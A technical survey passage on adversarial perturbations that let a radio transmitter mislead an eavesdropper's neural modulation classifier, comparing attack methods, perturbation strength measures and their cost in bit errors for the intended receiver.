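Sadeghi and Larsson use a variant, the fast gradient method, that keeps the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs: δ = r · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂. This puts more power into the samples to which the classifier is most sensitive, whereas the sign version gives every sample the same power. If the slopes follow a bell curve, the sign version raises the loss about 80% as much for the same power, so it would need roughly 2 dB more to match the variant.

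### Converting between measures of strength

Researchers report the strength of a perturbation in several ways, and the meaning of the symbol ε can vary from one paper to another. The signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) puts these measures on one scale. Maroto and colleagues argue for using the SPR instead of a fixed ε because radio signals differ so much in power that the same ε might be negligible for one signal and overwhelming for another.

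To choose ε for a desired SPR, Flowers and colleagues set the signal's energy per symbol to 1. FGSM adds an energy of ε² to the I value and ε² to the Q value of every sample, which makes 2ε² times the number of samples per symbol (sps). With the SPR in decibels, this gives

ε = √( 10^(−SPR/10) / (2 · sps) )

At an SPR of 10 dB and 8 samples per symbol, ε is the square root of 0.1/16, or about 0.079. The I and Q values of a QPSK signal on this scale have a typical size of 0.25, so the perturbation moves each of them by nearly a third of that size. At 20 dB, ε is 0.025, a tenth of the typical size.

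| Measure | Where it appears | Conversion to SPR |
|---|---|---|
| Es/Ej, energy per symbol of signal over perturbation | Flowers and colleagues | The same as the SPR |
| Perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) | Sadeghi and Larsson; Wen and colleagues | The inverse, so −20 dB becomes 20 dB |
| Energy cap r, for n samples of average power 1 | Hameed and colleagues | n/r²; for n = 128 and r = 3, 11.5 dB |
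| Step ε in every I and Q value, at average power 1 | FGSM on rescaled signals | 1/(2ε²); for ε = 0.1, 17 dB |

Sadeghi and Larsson suggest treating a perturbation as nearly imperceptible when its PNR is 0 dB or less, by analogy with image changes that people do not notice. The analogy is loose because a detector built for the purpose might still find a perturbation weaker than the noise, even though it is hard to see in a plot of the waveform.

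### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The slopes at x describe the loss only in the neighbourhood of x. After one long step they may have changed, and some of the changes that FGSM made may no longer help. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + β · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, s)) )

Here xᵗ is the signal after t steps and β is the step size. If a step exceeds the limit, the projection Π replaces the signal with the nearest permitted one. Under an energy cap, it multiplies the whole perturbation by r/‖δ‖₂. Under a cap on each individual number, it reduces any change larger than ε to ε. Hameed and colleagues used 20 steps with β = 0.2 and r = 3, and found that further steps made little difference because the total power stays capped.

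The names of these methods vary between papers. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) distinguishes PGD, which starts from a random point near the original input, from the basic iterative method (BIM), which starts from the input itself. Hameed and colleagues start from the input but call the method PGD. Maroto and colleagues prefer "projected gradient ascent" because the method increases the loss.

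The momentum iterative method (MIM) also uses gradients from earlier steps. In the notation of Owfi and colleagues, it updates a running total, g ← μg + ∇ₓL/‖∇ₓL‖₁, and then steps in the direction sign(g). Dividing by the norm puts all gradients on the same scale, and μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. The momentum helps the search get past small local peaks in the loss where plain PGD might stop. According to the survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026), Auto-PGD also uses momentum and adjusts the step size as it runs.

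*Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries* (2020) reports that using the power budget a fraction at a time over several steps does more damage than using it all in one step, but takes longer. A radio sending 100,000 symbols a second at 8 samples per symbol produces 6,250 slices of 128 samples every second. Twenty steps per slice would require 125,000 backward passes a second, a heavy load for a small battery-powered device, while one FGSM step per slice would require 6,250.

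### Searching for the least power

FGSM and PGD start with a power limit and do as much damage as they can within it. The transmitter can also turn the problem around and look for the weakest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to the label of x + δ differing from the label of x

Sadeghi and Larsson solve this approximately with a bisection search. For each wrong label, their algorithm finds the direction that most quickly lowers that label's loss, then tries a perturbation in that direction at half the maximum permitted strength. If the classifier still gives the true label, the algorithm tries three quarters; otherwise it tries one quarter, and so on. Ten halvings find the required strength to within about a thousandth of the maximum. After testing every wrong label, the algorithm keeps the perturbation that needed the least power.

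Other searches recalculate the direction as they go. DeepFool treats the nearby boundaries as flat, moves the signal to the nearest one, and repeats if the label has not changed. The Carlini–Wagner method (C&W) minimises ‖δ‖₂² plus c times a penalty that is high while the true label still has the top score. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and changing the label. The 2026 survey also reports that L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, needed less perturbation power than FGSM in a comparison on modulation classifiers.

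Searching for the weakest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision leaves more power for the message, but it puts the signal only just across the decision boundary. Flowers and colleagues rule out such searches for a transmitter protecting its own signal, because the channel's random changes can push the signal back across. A transmitter could strengthen the perturbation to add a safety margin, but that would leave less power for the message.

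### One perturbation for many signals

All these methods produce a perturbation for one slice of signal. The transmitter can instead calculate a universal perturbation once, store it and add it to every slice. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) regard this as a practical way to mislead a classifier because the perturbation does not depend on the data (*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*).

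The original method builds the pattern gradually. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) describes a version that uses DeepFool. The algorithm adds the current pattern to a sample signal and checks whether the classifier misclassifies the result. If the classifier is still correct, DeepFool finds a further change that pushes the signal across the classifier's decision boundary, and the algorithm adds that change to the pattern. It shrinks the pattern whenever it exceeds the power limit, then moves on to the next signal.

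Sadeghi and Larsson calculate the gradient for each of N sample signals, scale all the gradients to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix. Principal component analysis then finds the direction the rows have most in common, and the perturbation is that direction multiplied by the permitted strength. With 50 sample signals, this took 0.3 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for the gradual method, and it misled the classifier more often. The analysis doesn't determine the direction's sign, because the opposite direction fits the gradients equally well, so a careful sender would test both.

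A universal pattern is also useful when the emitter does not know the exact signal reaching the classifier. For this case, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) applies the same analysis to perturbations that already account for the channel between a third-party emitter and the receiver.

However, a universal perturbation is far less effective than one calculated for each signal. At an SPR of 10 dB, Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation halved the 2016 network's accuracy, which was still a far larger drop than Gaussian noise of the same power caused.

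### When the perturbation reaches the classifier untouched

In 2018, Sadeghi and Larsson were the first to show that small perturbations can defeat a neural modulation classifier. They trained the 2016 network on half of RML2016.10a and applied their minimum-power search to the other half. At a PNR of 0 dB, where the perturbation is as strong as the noise, the network mislabelled every signal at all three noise levels they plotted. Perturbations at least ten times weaker than the noise still lowered its accuracy considerably. In this direct-access test, they added the perturbation to recorded samples that already contained noise.

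Flowers and colleagues ran a similar test with FGSM. They cut a noise-free signal into slices of 128 samples, calculated a perturbation for each slice and fed the perturbed slices to a network trained on RML2016.10a. Even at an SPR of 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, it lowered accuracy more than Gaussian noise of equal power. At 10 dB, accuracy fell below random guessing. This can happen because a perturbation that raises the loss steers the classifier away from the right answer, whereas noise can at worst leave it with no information.

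Flowers and colleagues found that Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger than the perturbation to do the same damage. Maroto and colleagues, who perturbed the cleanest signals in RML2016.10a at an SPR of 20 dB, found that noise needed about 28 dB more power for a similar drop. The two results probably differ partly because Flowers and colleagues used a stronger perturbation. At their SPR of 10 dB, the step is so large that the slopes at its starting point are a poor guide. Noise also hurt their classifier surprisingly badly. Their result implies that it fails at an SNR of about 2 dB, where the same design scores around 80% on the dataset's own test signals. The 8 dB figure may therefore understate the advantage of a calculated perturbation over noise.

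#### Longer inputs

The step of 0.079 is over ten times the 0.007 that was enough to mislead an image classifier in a well-known demonstration with a photograph of a panda. Flowers and colleagues note that the image had at least 196,608 numbers, while the signal had 256, and they tested whether longer inputs make a modulation classifier easier to mislead. They used their three networks for slices of 128, 256 and 512 samples, all trained on the same five schemes.

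The longest input was the most accurate on clean signals, but the middle one became more accurate once the SPR fell below 55 dB, where the step is only 0.00044. Below 15 dB, the shortest input was the most accurate and the longest was the least. This is as expected, because many small changes add up when they all push the classifier's output in the same direction. An eavesdropper who uses longer slices to identify clean signals better therefore also gives the transmitter more numbers to change.

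Maroto and colleagues found the same pattern across datasets, using 20 steps of PGD against the 2016 design:

| Dataset | Samples per signal | Unperturbed | SPR 25 dB | SPR 20 dB | SPR 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a | 128 | 58.6% | 44.4% | 32.5% | 16.8% |
| RML2018.01a | 1,024 | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Their own, 16 digital schemes at 20 dB SNR | 1,024 | 100% | 25.8% | 4.8% | 0.4% |

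The datasets differ in more than length, and the first two include signals too noisy for the classifier to identify even without a perturbation. The last row shows the perturbation's effect most clearly because accuracy started at 100%. There, a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power was enough to leave fewer than one signal in twenty correctly labelled.

#### Differences between schemes and classifiers

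When Flowers and colleagues perturbed single signals, the classifier first misclassified BPSK as other linear schemes, which have fixed points on the I/Q plane. At the highest perturbation strengths, it misclassified their 16-QAM example as 64-QAM by only a narrow margin, and a weaker perturbation would have produced a clearer error.

The BPSK example also shows that an FGSM perturbation can be easy to see. BPSK carries the whole message in the I values, so the Q values should be close to zero. FGSM moves every value by exactly ε, so the perturbation appears in the Q values as a square wave that anyone plotting the samples would notice.

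Classifiers with hand-made features are also vulnerable. Maroto and colleagues tested one that uses high-order cumulants on BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM, with perturbations calculated against that classifier. At an SPR of 25 dB, its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 27.8%, close to the 25% of random guessing, while the 2016 network still reached 50%. Cumulants are insensitive to Gaussian noise, but a perturbation that depends on the signal is not Gaussian and can change them greatly. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that such classifiers are largely immune, though that view may hold for perturbations designed against a neural network, which are not designed to disturb the cumulants. In the same test, a larger residual network, a design with shortcut connections between layers, fell to 39.3%, so its higher accuracy on clean signals did not protect it.

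### How later methods compare

Against an unprotected classifier, the newer methods improve on FGSM only modestly, because FGSM already succeeds most of the time. Wen and colleagues compared five methods at an SPR of 20 dB, on 26 schemes with 1,024 samples per signal and an SNR of 18 dB. Their target was ResNet18, a residual network. Without any filter in front of the classifier, the fooling rates were:

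| Method | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% |
| Minimum-power method | 92.6% |
| Their dual-domain method | 92.8% |
| C&W | 97.0% |
| PGD | 97.7% |

PGD left 2.3% of the signals correctly labelled, against 8.1% for FGSM, a difference that matters when nearly all of a transmitter's slices must be mislabelled. The dual-domain method misleads the classifier less often than PGD, but its perturbation survives the eavesdropper's filter. It applies the filter to the gradient before each step, which steers the search towards changes that the filter will let through. Afterwards it keeps the perturbation only at the samples to which the classifier is most sensitive, as identified by a standard heat-map technique.

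The choice of method matters more when the classifier has some protection. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, used six waveform types and clean signals. PGD, with the change to each number capped at 0.1, reduced their unprotected classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 33%. They then placed an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a signal, in front of the classifier. With the same cap, accuracy was 84% under FGSM but 54% under PGD.

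Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in October 2026 on the 24 schemes of RML2018.01a at an SNR of 10 dB. A denoising network cleaned each signal before a residual network classified it. The table gives the classifier's accuracy at the weakest and strongest settings of each method, with the denoiser at the setting they recommend. Without a perturbation, accuracy was 70.0%.

| Method | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
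|---|---|---|
| MIM | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| BIM | 40.3% | 35.4% |
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| AutoAttack (four methods combined) | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| C&W | 63.7% | 61.3% |

MIM was clearly the most effective, and its lead grew as the perturbations got stronger. MIM, BIM and PGD are directly comparable because they had the same caps, from 0.1 to 0.2 on each number. DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that works and probably used much less power, which partly explains their poor results. Those results also support the concern about minimum-power searches, because the denoiser had to move the signals only a little to bring them back across the boundary.

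## Keeping the message readable for the intended receiver

In most experiments, the intended receiver does not know about the perturbation. In *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020) consider a modern transmitter talking to an older radio that is hard to modify. The transmitter therefore needs a perturbation that harms the classifier much more than an ordinary demodulator.

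### The perturbation as extra noise

Treating the perturbation as independent noise, whose power adds to that of the existing noise, gives a first estimate of the damage. Suppose the SNR is 20 dB, so the noise has 1% of the signal's power, and the perturbation has 7% (an SPR of 11.5 dB). Together they have 8%, so the effective SNR is 1/0.08 = 12.5, or about 11 dB, which is 9 dB lower than without the perturbation.

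The perturbation lowers the effective SNR less on a noisier link. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise already has 10% of the signal's power, and a perturbation that adds another 7% lowers the effective SNR by only 2.3 dB. Raising the transmit power strengthens the perturbation along with the signal, so the effective SNR always stays below the SPR of 11.5 dB.

How much this matters depends on the modulation scheme. The two middle columns below give theoretical textbook bit error rates, without error correction, for SNRs of 20 dB and 11 dB at the demodulator. The last column gives the SPR at which the perturbation equals half the smallest gap between constellation points. Below that SPR, the perturbation can push a symbol closer to a wrong point than to the right one, even without noise.

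| Scheme | BER at 20 dB | BER at 11 dB | SPR at which the perturbation spans half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | practically 0 | 3 in 10 million | 0 dB |
| QPSK | practically 0 | 2 in 10,000 | 3 dB |
| 8PSK | 2 in 100 million | 2 in 100 | 8.3 dB |
| 16-QAM | 3 in a million | 4 in 100 | 10 dB |
| 64-QAM | 1 in 100 | 13 in 100 | 16.2 dB |

A perturbation with 7% of the signal's power is thus almost harmless to BPSK and ruinous to 64-QAM, at least in theory.

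The comparison with noise is only a rough guide. The receiver's filter removes most of any disturbance outside the signal's own band, and at 8 samples per symbol it weakens an evenly spread disturbance by up to 9 dB relative to the signal. But a calculated perturbation may not be evenly spread, and it can do more harm than noise of the same power. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports slightly more decoding errors from perturbations than from equally strong Gaussian noise, especially at high SNR, and a consistent trend when real radios sent the signals. The study needed newly generated signals because the RadioML data do not include the bits each example encodes, which is one reason so few experiments on deceiving classifiers report a BER.

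### The cost without error correction

Flowers and colleagues measured the simplest form of the trade-off between misleading the classifier and keeping the message readable. They perturbed BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM signals with FGSM, added Gaussian noise, and recorded the demodulator's bit errors and the classifier's labels. The tests were all simulated, although they call them over-the-air. The signals had no error correction, and the intended receiver was perfectly synchronised.

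BPSK gave the best results. At an SPR of 8 dB, the transmitter needed about 2 dB more power to match the error rate of an unperturbed signal at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper with a strong signal was wrong nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still identified BPSK in 20% of cases. Bringing the eavesdropper's accuracy close to zero more generally required a stronger perturbation, at an SPR of 4 dB. The transmitter then needed about 4 dB more power, or two and a half times as much. Above an SNR of 15 dB, even this perturbation had no noticeable effect on the error rate.

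At an SPR of 8 dB, the perturbation takes 14% of the transmitted power, and at 4 dB it takes 28%. On a fixed power budget, this alone weakens the message by 0.6 and 1.5 dB respectively. Transmitting at higher power can make up for the loss, but the extra power also reaches the eavesdropper and makes the transmission easier to detect.

BPSK did much better than it would have if the perturbation acted like noise. Noise at an SPR of 8 dB would cap the link at an effective SNR of 8 dB, and no amount of power could restore the error rate of a 10 dB link. FGSM probably does less damage for two reasons. It puts half its power into the Q values, which a BPSK demodulator ignores. It also changes every value by the same amount, whereas noise is occasionally much larger than average, and those rare large values cause most of the errors on a good link.

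The other schemes tolerate less perturbation. QPSK needed about 4 dB more power to offset a perturbation that brought the classifier's accuracy below 20%. With 8PSK, bit errors appeared even without noise at an SPR of 8 dB or lower, close to the 8.3 dB limit estimated from the spacing of its constellation points. Extra power cannot remove such errors, so Flowers and colleagues conclude that hiding 8PSK this well would require error correction.

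Strong perturbations were counterproductive for 16-QAM. Without any noise, they made 16% of the bits wrong at an SPR of 4 dB and 25% at 0 dB. Random noise of the same strength at the demodulator would give about 19% and 29%, so treating the perturbation as noise gives a good estimate of the bit errors here. At equal bit error rates, the classifier was more accurate on these heavily perturbed signals than on unperturbed signals in heavier noise. If so many errors were acceptable, lowering the transmit power would have hidden the modulation better. Weaker perturbations of 16-QAM did work when the eavesdropper had a very clear signal.

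FGSM is a crude method, so these penalties are probably larger than necessary. *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems* (DelVecchio, 2020) reports a direct-access test in which the momentum iterative method matched FGSM's effect on the classifier with about 10 dB less perturbation power, at SPRs between 0 and 15 dB. A 10 dB reduction would remove most of the penalty for BPSK and QPSK.

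The same experiments gave poor results for a transmitter that wants a particular wrong label. When the original signal was QPSK or AM-DSB, the success rate for most target labels stayed below 50% until the SPR fell to around 0 dB, where DelVecchio considers reliable communication highly unlikely.

### Eight schemes with a rate-2/3 code

Hameed and colleagues used error correction and tested eight modulation schemes: the four that Flowers and colleagues used, plus 64-QAM, PAM4, GFSK and CPFSK. Their transmitter uses a convolutional code of rate 2/3, which computes each transmitted bit from several recent data bits. The receiver first assigns each transmitted bit a value of 0 or 1, and a Viterbi decoder then finds the data that best fit the whole sequence.

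For each scheme, Hameed and colleagues generated about 245,000 I/Q samples, cut them into blocks of 128 and kept the last 300 blocks for testing. They repeated the test 20 times. The eavesdropper's classifier was a convolutional network that O'Shea and Hoydis published in 2017. They trained a separate copy for every SNR from −20 to 20 dB, so the eavesdropper always had a classifier suited to the conditions. Without a perturbation, its accuracy was close to 90% at high SNR.

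Their basic scheme is PGD with an energy cap. It ignores the noise and the intended receiver's errors, and relies on the cap to keep the damage small. They tried several sizes and chose r = 3, which gives the 7% in the example above. At an SNR of 20 dB, the classifier's accuracy changed as follows.

| Scheme | Unperturbed | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
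| PAM4 | 100% | 9.6% |
| 16-QAM | 48% | 37.6% |
| 64-QAM | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |

The calculated perturbation lowered the classifier's average accuracy over the eight modulation schemes from 87% to 33%, while random noise of the same energy hardly lowered it. No single scheme's accuracy was close to that average. The classifier almost never recognised four of the perturbed schemes but still recognised CPFSK nearly every time, so a transmitter using CPFSK would have used 7% of its power on a perturbation that had almost no effect.

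Hameed and colleagues plotted the perturbed signals and found that CPFSK kept its shape on the I/Q plane and that BPSK still looked unlike any other scheme. The plots do not explain why the results for GFSK, a close relative of CPFSK, were so different. Hameed and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the classifier gave. If it mistook most of the GFSK signals for CPFSK, an eavesdropper would still have known to measure frequency. BPSK's resistance can largely be overcome with a much stronger perturbation, under which BPSK stays readable. At an SPR of 8 dB, Flowers and colleagues hid it almost completely from an eavesdropper with a clear signal.

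The basic scheme started to work at an SNR of about −5 dB. The classifier's accuracy on perturbed signals kept rising until 0 dB, because the falling noise improved accuracy more than the perturbation reduced it. Accuracy dropped at higher SNRs.

#### What the intended receiver lost

The intended receiver made no errors with BPSK, QPSK, GFSK or CPFSK in a simulation that varied the perturbation's SPR from 21 dB to 5.5 dB against a classifier trained at an SNR of 10 dB. The repeated test blocks hold only about 64,000 BPSK data bits, so if Hameed and colleagues counted errors on those blocks, the true error rate could still be as high as one in 20,000.

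With 8PSK, the calculated perturbation was worse for the receiver than random noise of equal energy. The perturbation caused errors until the SNR exceeded 12 dB, while the noise caused none above 5 dB.

The perturbation damaged 64-QAM by far the most. Its error rate remained high however good the channel was, and 16-QAM behaved similarly with somewhat fewer errors. An SPR of 11.5 dB is well below the 16.2 dB at which a perturbation spans half the gap between 64-QAM points, so the code had to correct errors that the transmitter itself had caused. The method also gives the least protection to a transmitter that needs 64-QAM for its data rate, because the classifier already confused the two QAM schemes about half the time and the perturbation lowered its accuracy by only 10 to 15 percentage points.

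### Taking the receiver's errors into account

Making the perturbation smaller reduces the intended receiver's errors but also makes the eavesdropper's classifier more accurate. Hameed and colleagues instead looked for perturbations of the same size that point in directions the receiver can tolerate. To find them, the transmitter has to simulate both the intended receiver and the eavesdropper while it calculates the perturbation.

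The first of their two methods subtracts the error rate from the classifier's loss and maximises the difference:

L(θ, x̄ + z₂, s) − λ · e(x̄ + z₁, w)

Here x̄ is the perturbed signal, w is the message in bits, and e is the share of those bits the receiver decodes wrongly. z₁ and z₂ are the noise at the intended receiver and at the eavesdropper. The algorithm draws new random noise at every step so the perturbation works on average, not just for one instance of noise. The weight λ sets how much classifier loss the transmitter will give up to avoid bit errors.

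Hameed and colleagues tried λ = 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and computed the error rate e over 100 blocks at a time. For 64-QAM, 100 blocks contain 6,400 data bits, so one more wrong bit raises e by only 0.00016, which is why such large values of λ make sense. With λ = 1, the algorithm would practically ignore the extra error. With λ = 1,000 the error counts for 0.16, and with λ = 1,000,000 it counts for 156, far more than the classifier's loss can usually increase. At the highest setting, the algorithm in effect avoids errors first and misleads the classifier only as far as that allows.

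#### Estimating a slope for bit errors

PGD needs to know how e changes when each sample changes, and for a single received signal that slope is useless. A slight change in one sample normally flips no bits, so the slope is zero, and when a bit does flip, e jumps. Hameed and colleagues estimate a usable slope by trial, with a technique called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA):

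∇e ≈ (1/K) Σₖ [ e(y + ηrₖ, w) − e(y − ηrₖ, w) ] / (2η) · rₖ

Each rₖ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each sample of the received signal y, and η is a small step. The algorithm shifts all the samples at once according to rₖ, decodes the result and counts the errors. It then shifts them the opposite way and counts again. Over many trials the influence of the other samples averages out, so if raising a certain sample tends to cause errors, the trials in which it went up will have more errors on average than those in which it went down.

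The averaging takes a lot of computation. With K = 400, each estimate requires 800 runs of the decoder, and 20 steps of PGD require 16,000. To make this feasible, Hameed and colleagues decoded 100 blocks (12,800 samples) together. A radio sending 100,000 symbols a second at 8 samples per symbol produces that many samples in 16 milliseconds, so it would have to run the decoder a million times a second to keep up. It would also have to delay each transmission until all 100 blocks were ready.

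The estimate is rough too, since 400 random trials are too few to separate the effects of 12,800 samples well. Hameed and colleagues expect that giving each block its own estimate would improve their results.

#### Moving only where errors stay constant

Their second method needs no λ. It removes from each step the part that would change the error rate. If g is the gradient of the classifier's loss and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, in which errors increase fastest, the algorithm moves along

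g′ = g − ⟨g, d⟩ d

where ⟨g, d⟩ measures how far g points along d. In two dimensions, with g = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the step direction becomes (0, 4). The algorithm gives up the 3 units of progress that would have cost errors and keeps the other 4. In a space with 256 dimensions, giving up one direction usually sacrifices little. The error rate can still change, because d is only an estimate and the steps are not infinitely small.

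#### Results

At SNRs of 12 dB and above, both methods misled the classifier about as well as the basic scheme but caused far fewer errors for 8PSK and 64-QAM. The first method needed a large λ to do this, while the second nearly matched it with no parameter to tune. With a large λ, a perturbed 64-QAM signal had no more errors than one with random noise of equal energy, which barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Hameed and colleagues found similar error rates when the eavesdropper used a decision tree instead of a network.

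These results show that much of the basic scheme's harm to reception is avoidable. However, they come from only 400 test blocks, and 64-QAM still had many more errors than without a perturbation.

### Buying reliability with a lower code rate

When Hameed and colleagues lowered the code rate for 64-QAM from 2/3 to 1/2, with λ = 1,000,000, the intended receiver no longer made errors at SNRs of 16 dB and above. The eavesdropper's classifier was also less accurate than at the 2/3 rate. The spare error correction can also allow a stronger perturbation, which Hameed and colleagues used against an eavesdropper that had retrained its classifier on more varied data.

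Lowering the code rate from 2/3 to 1/2 cuts the data rate by a quarter, from four data bits per 64-QAM symbol to three. A transmitter could also send three data bits per symbol by using 16-QAM with a code rate of 3/4. The 16-QAM points are twice as far apart, but the code leaves less redundancy for correcting errors. Hameed and colleagues did not compare such alternatives, so it is unclear whether 64-QAM with a stronger code is the best way to send a given amount of data while hiding the modulation.

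### Training a network to perturb the signal

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley proposed a faster approach in a second 2019 paper, presented at the military communications conference MILCOM. The transmitter trains a neural network beforehand instead of solving an optimisation problem for every block. The network takes in a clean signal and outputs a perturbation in one forward pass, so the transmitter doesn't need to compute gradients or run a decoder during transmission.

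DelVecchio sets out the loss that the network minimises in training, which is a weighted sum of three parts:

- The *adversarial loss* is p², where p is the probability that the eavesdropper's classifier gives to the true modulation scheme.
- The *communication loss* is EVM² + I · EVM. The error vector magnitude (EVM) is the distance between a symbol's clean and perturbed positions. I is 1 if the perturbation alone makes the receiver decode the wrong symbol and 0 if it does not, so a shift that causes an error costs more.
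- The *power loss* is zero as long as the SPR stays above a chosen limit, and grows quickly once the SPR falls below it.

Changing the weights changes how the network trades off communication against evasion. A transmitter on a poor link can give more weight to communication, and one at risk of interception can give more to evasion.

The simulated eavesdropper recorded 8 samples per symbol and did not filter them, so it took in a much wider band than the signal occupied. The network exploited this by putting much of its perturbation outside the signal's band, where the intended receiver's filter would remove it but the classifier would still receive it. This kept the intended receiver's error rate down, but an eavesdropper with a suitable filter could remove that part of the perturbation too. The perturbed signals also had 8 to 10% more power than the original ones, which gave the transmitter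 a small unfair advantage.

### Adding error correction to the training

In 2020 DelVecchio and colleagues revised the network and included error correction in its training. The new network has three convolutional layers and outputs the complete signal to transmit instead of a perturbation to add. The transmitter scales that signal to the original power, which removes the earlier advantage.

They also changed the three losses. The adversarial loss became −log(1 − p), which rises without limit as the classifier grows certain of the true scheme. The power loss became the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's, so that every reduction in power helps. The communication loss became

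BER × EVM

where the BER is the one after the noise has acted and the receiver has decoded the error-correcting code. This product is another way around the problem that Hameed and colleagues solved with SPSA. The BER has no usable slope, but the EVM does, so the EVM provides the direction of each adjustment to the network and the BER provides its size.

The formula also lets the network exploit an error-correcting code without being given a description of it. If the decoder repairs every error, the BER is zero and so is the communication loss, no matter how far the symbols have moved. Training therefore penalises only the errors that the code cannot repair, and the network can cause the others without increasing the communication loss.

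DelVecchio and colleagues used Hamming codes, which protect small groups of bits separately. The (7,4) code turns four data bits into seven and can repair one wrong bit among the seven. The (12,8) code turns eight into twelve. A coded stream might contain patterns that affect the classifier, so the transmitter also scrambled the coded bits in a fixed way to make them look random. During training and testing, the intended receiver and the eavesdropper each had an SNR between 5 and 15 dB, chosen independently, and the eavesdropper started its slices up to 8 samples late.

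With the (7,4) code, the QPSK link reached a BER of one in a thousand at an SNR 1.5 to 2 dB lower than with a network trained and used without coding. The eavesdropper's accuracy rose slightly over about half of the SNR range and stayed the same over the rest. When DelVecchio and colleagues instead compared two networks that degraded the link about equally, the one trained with coding misled the eavesdropper more often.

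It is less clear how much of this gain came from the training and how much from the code itself. To separate the two, DelVecchio and colleagues sent coded signals through the network trained without coding. The network trained with coding still had roughly 25% better communication performance. If this means 25% fewer bit errors, the improvement is modest, because on an ordinary QPSK link at that error rate one more decibel of SNR cuts the errors nearly fourfold. Most of the 1.5 to 2 dB would then come from the code correcting errors, as it would for any perturbation.

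A code helps only when the link is already fairly good. According to DelVecchio's theoretical curves for QPSK, the (7,4) code does worse than no code at SNRs below about 9 dB, because blocks with two or more wrong bits become common and the decoder cannot repair them. In that range, the transmitter would have to weaken the perturbation instead.

In further tests for the thesis, DelVecchio found a similar pattern with other schemes and codes. Coding improved communication substantially for 8PSK. With a rate-1/2 convolutional code on QPSK, a network trained with little weight on keeping the perturbation weak improved both the BER and the evasion. For 16-QAM at an SNR of 12 dB, the trade-off remained, and increasing that weight reduced the receiver's errors but let the eavesdropper classify the signal correctly more often.

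DelVecchio also tried to build knowledge of the code into the network by matching the length of its filters to the code's blocks. A network matched to the (12,8) code worked better with that code than with the (7,4) code, mainly in misleading the eavesdropper. Unmatched networks worked equally well with both codes. A radio that often switches codes would probably do better with the unmatched design, which needs no change of architecture.

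### Inside or outside the signal's band

The revised network kept more of its perturbation within the signal's band than the 2019 version, but some still fell outside it. In *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020) traced this to the communication loss. They trained one network on QPSK with that loss alone and another with the power loss alone. The two networks gave the same bit error rates and classifier accuracy, but different spectra. The power loss produced a perturbation shaped like a weaker copy of the signal's own spectrum, while the communication loss let the perturbation spill into neighbouring frequencies, where it does not affect the intended receiver.

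DelVecchio and colleagues therefore replaced the power loss with one that measures the difference between the spectra of the original signal and the perturbation at every frequency, then averages the results. They tried squaring the differences, and also the Huber loss, which squares small differences but gives large ones less weight than squaring would. The Huber loss kept the perturbation much closer to the signal's band than squaring did, but disturbed the band itself more. They judged these results mostly by looking at plots of the spectra.

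DelVecchio's simpler remedy was to have the network change the symbols before the pulse-shaping filter instead of the samples after it, so that the filter confines the perturbation to the signal's band. For QPSK, this made both the error rate and the evasion slightly worse.

Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. The intended receiver and a competent eavesdropper both filter the signal to roughly the same band, so a perturbation that reaches the classifier will largely reach the demodulator too. The intended receiver's error rate is therefore especially important for perturbations designed to survive filtering, but experimenters do not always measure it. Wen and colleagues report fooling rates of about 90% after filtering at an SPR of 20 dB, on a dataset that includes 256-QAM, but give no bit error rates. A perturbation that weak should be harmless for BPSK or QPSK. For 256-QAM, a perturbation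 equal to half the gap between neighbouring points has an SPR of about 22 dB, so one at 20 dB is larger than that and could make the receiver misread symbols even on a channel without noise.

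## What noise, timing, filtering and fading do to the perturbation

The transmitter calculates a perturbation for one exact list of numbers, but its amplifier, the radio channel and the eavesdropper's receiver all change those numbers before they reach the classifier. The classifier can usually still recognise an unperturbed signal, because it was trained on signals with similar changes. A perturbation doesn't tolerate these changes unless the transmitter designs it to.

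### Amplifiers and converters

A power amplifier working near its maximum output compresses the strongest peaks of a signal. Its output for the signal and perturbation together then differs from the sum of its outputs for each alone, so the transmitted perturbation is distorted. Flowers and colleagues named this as a possible obstacle but did not simulate it.

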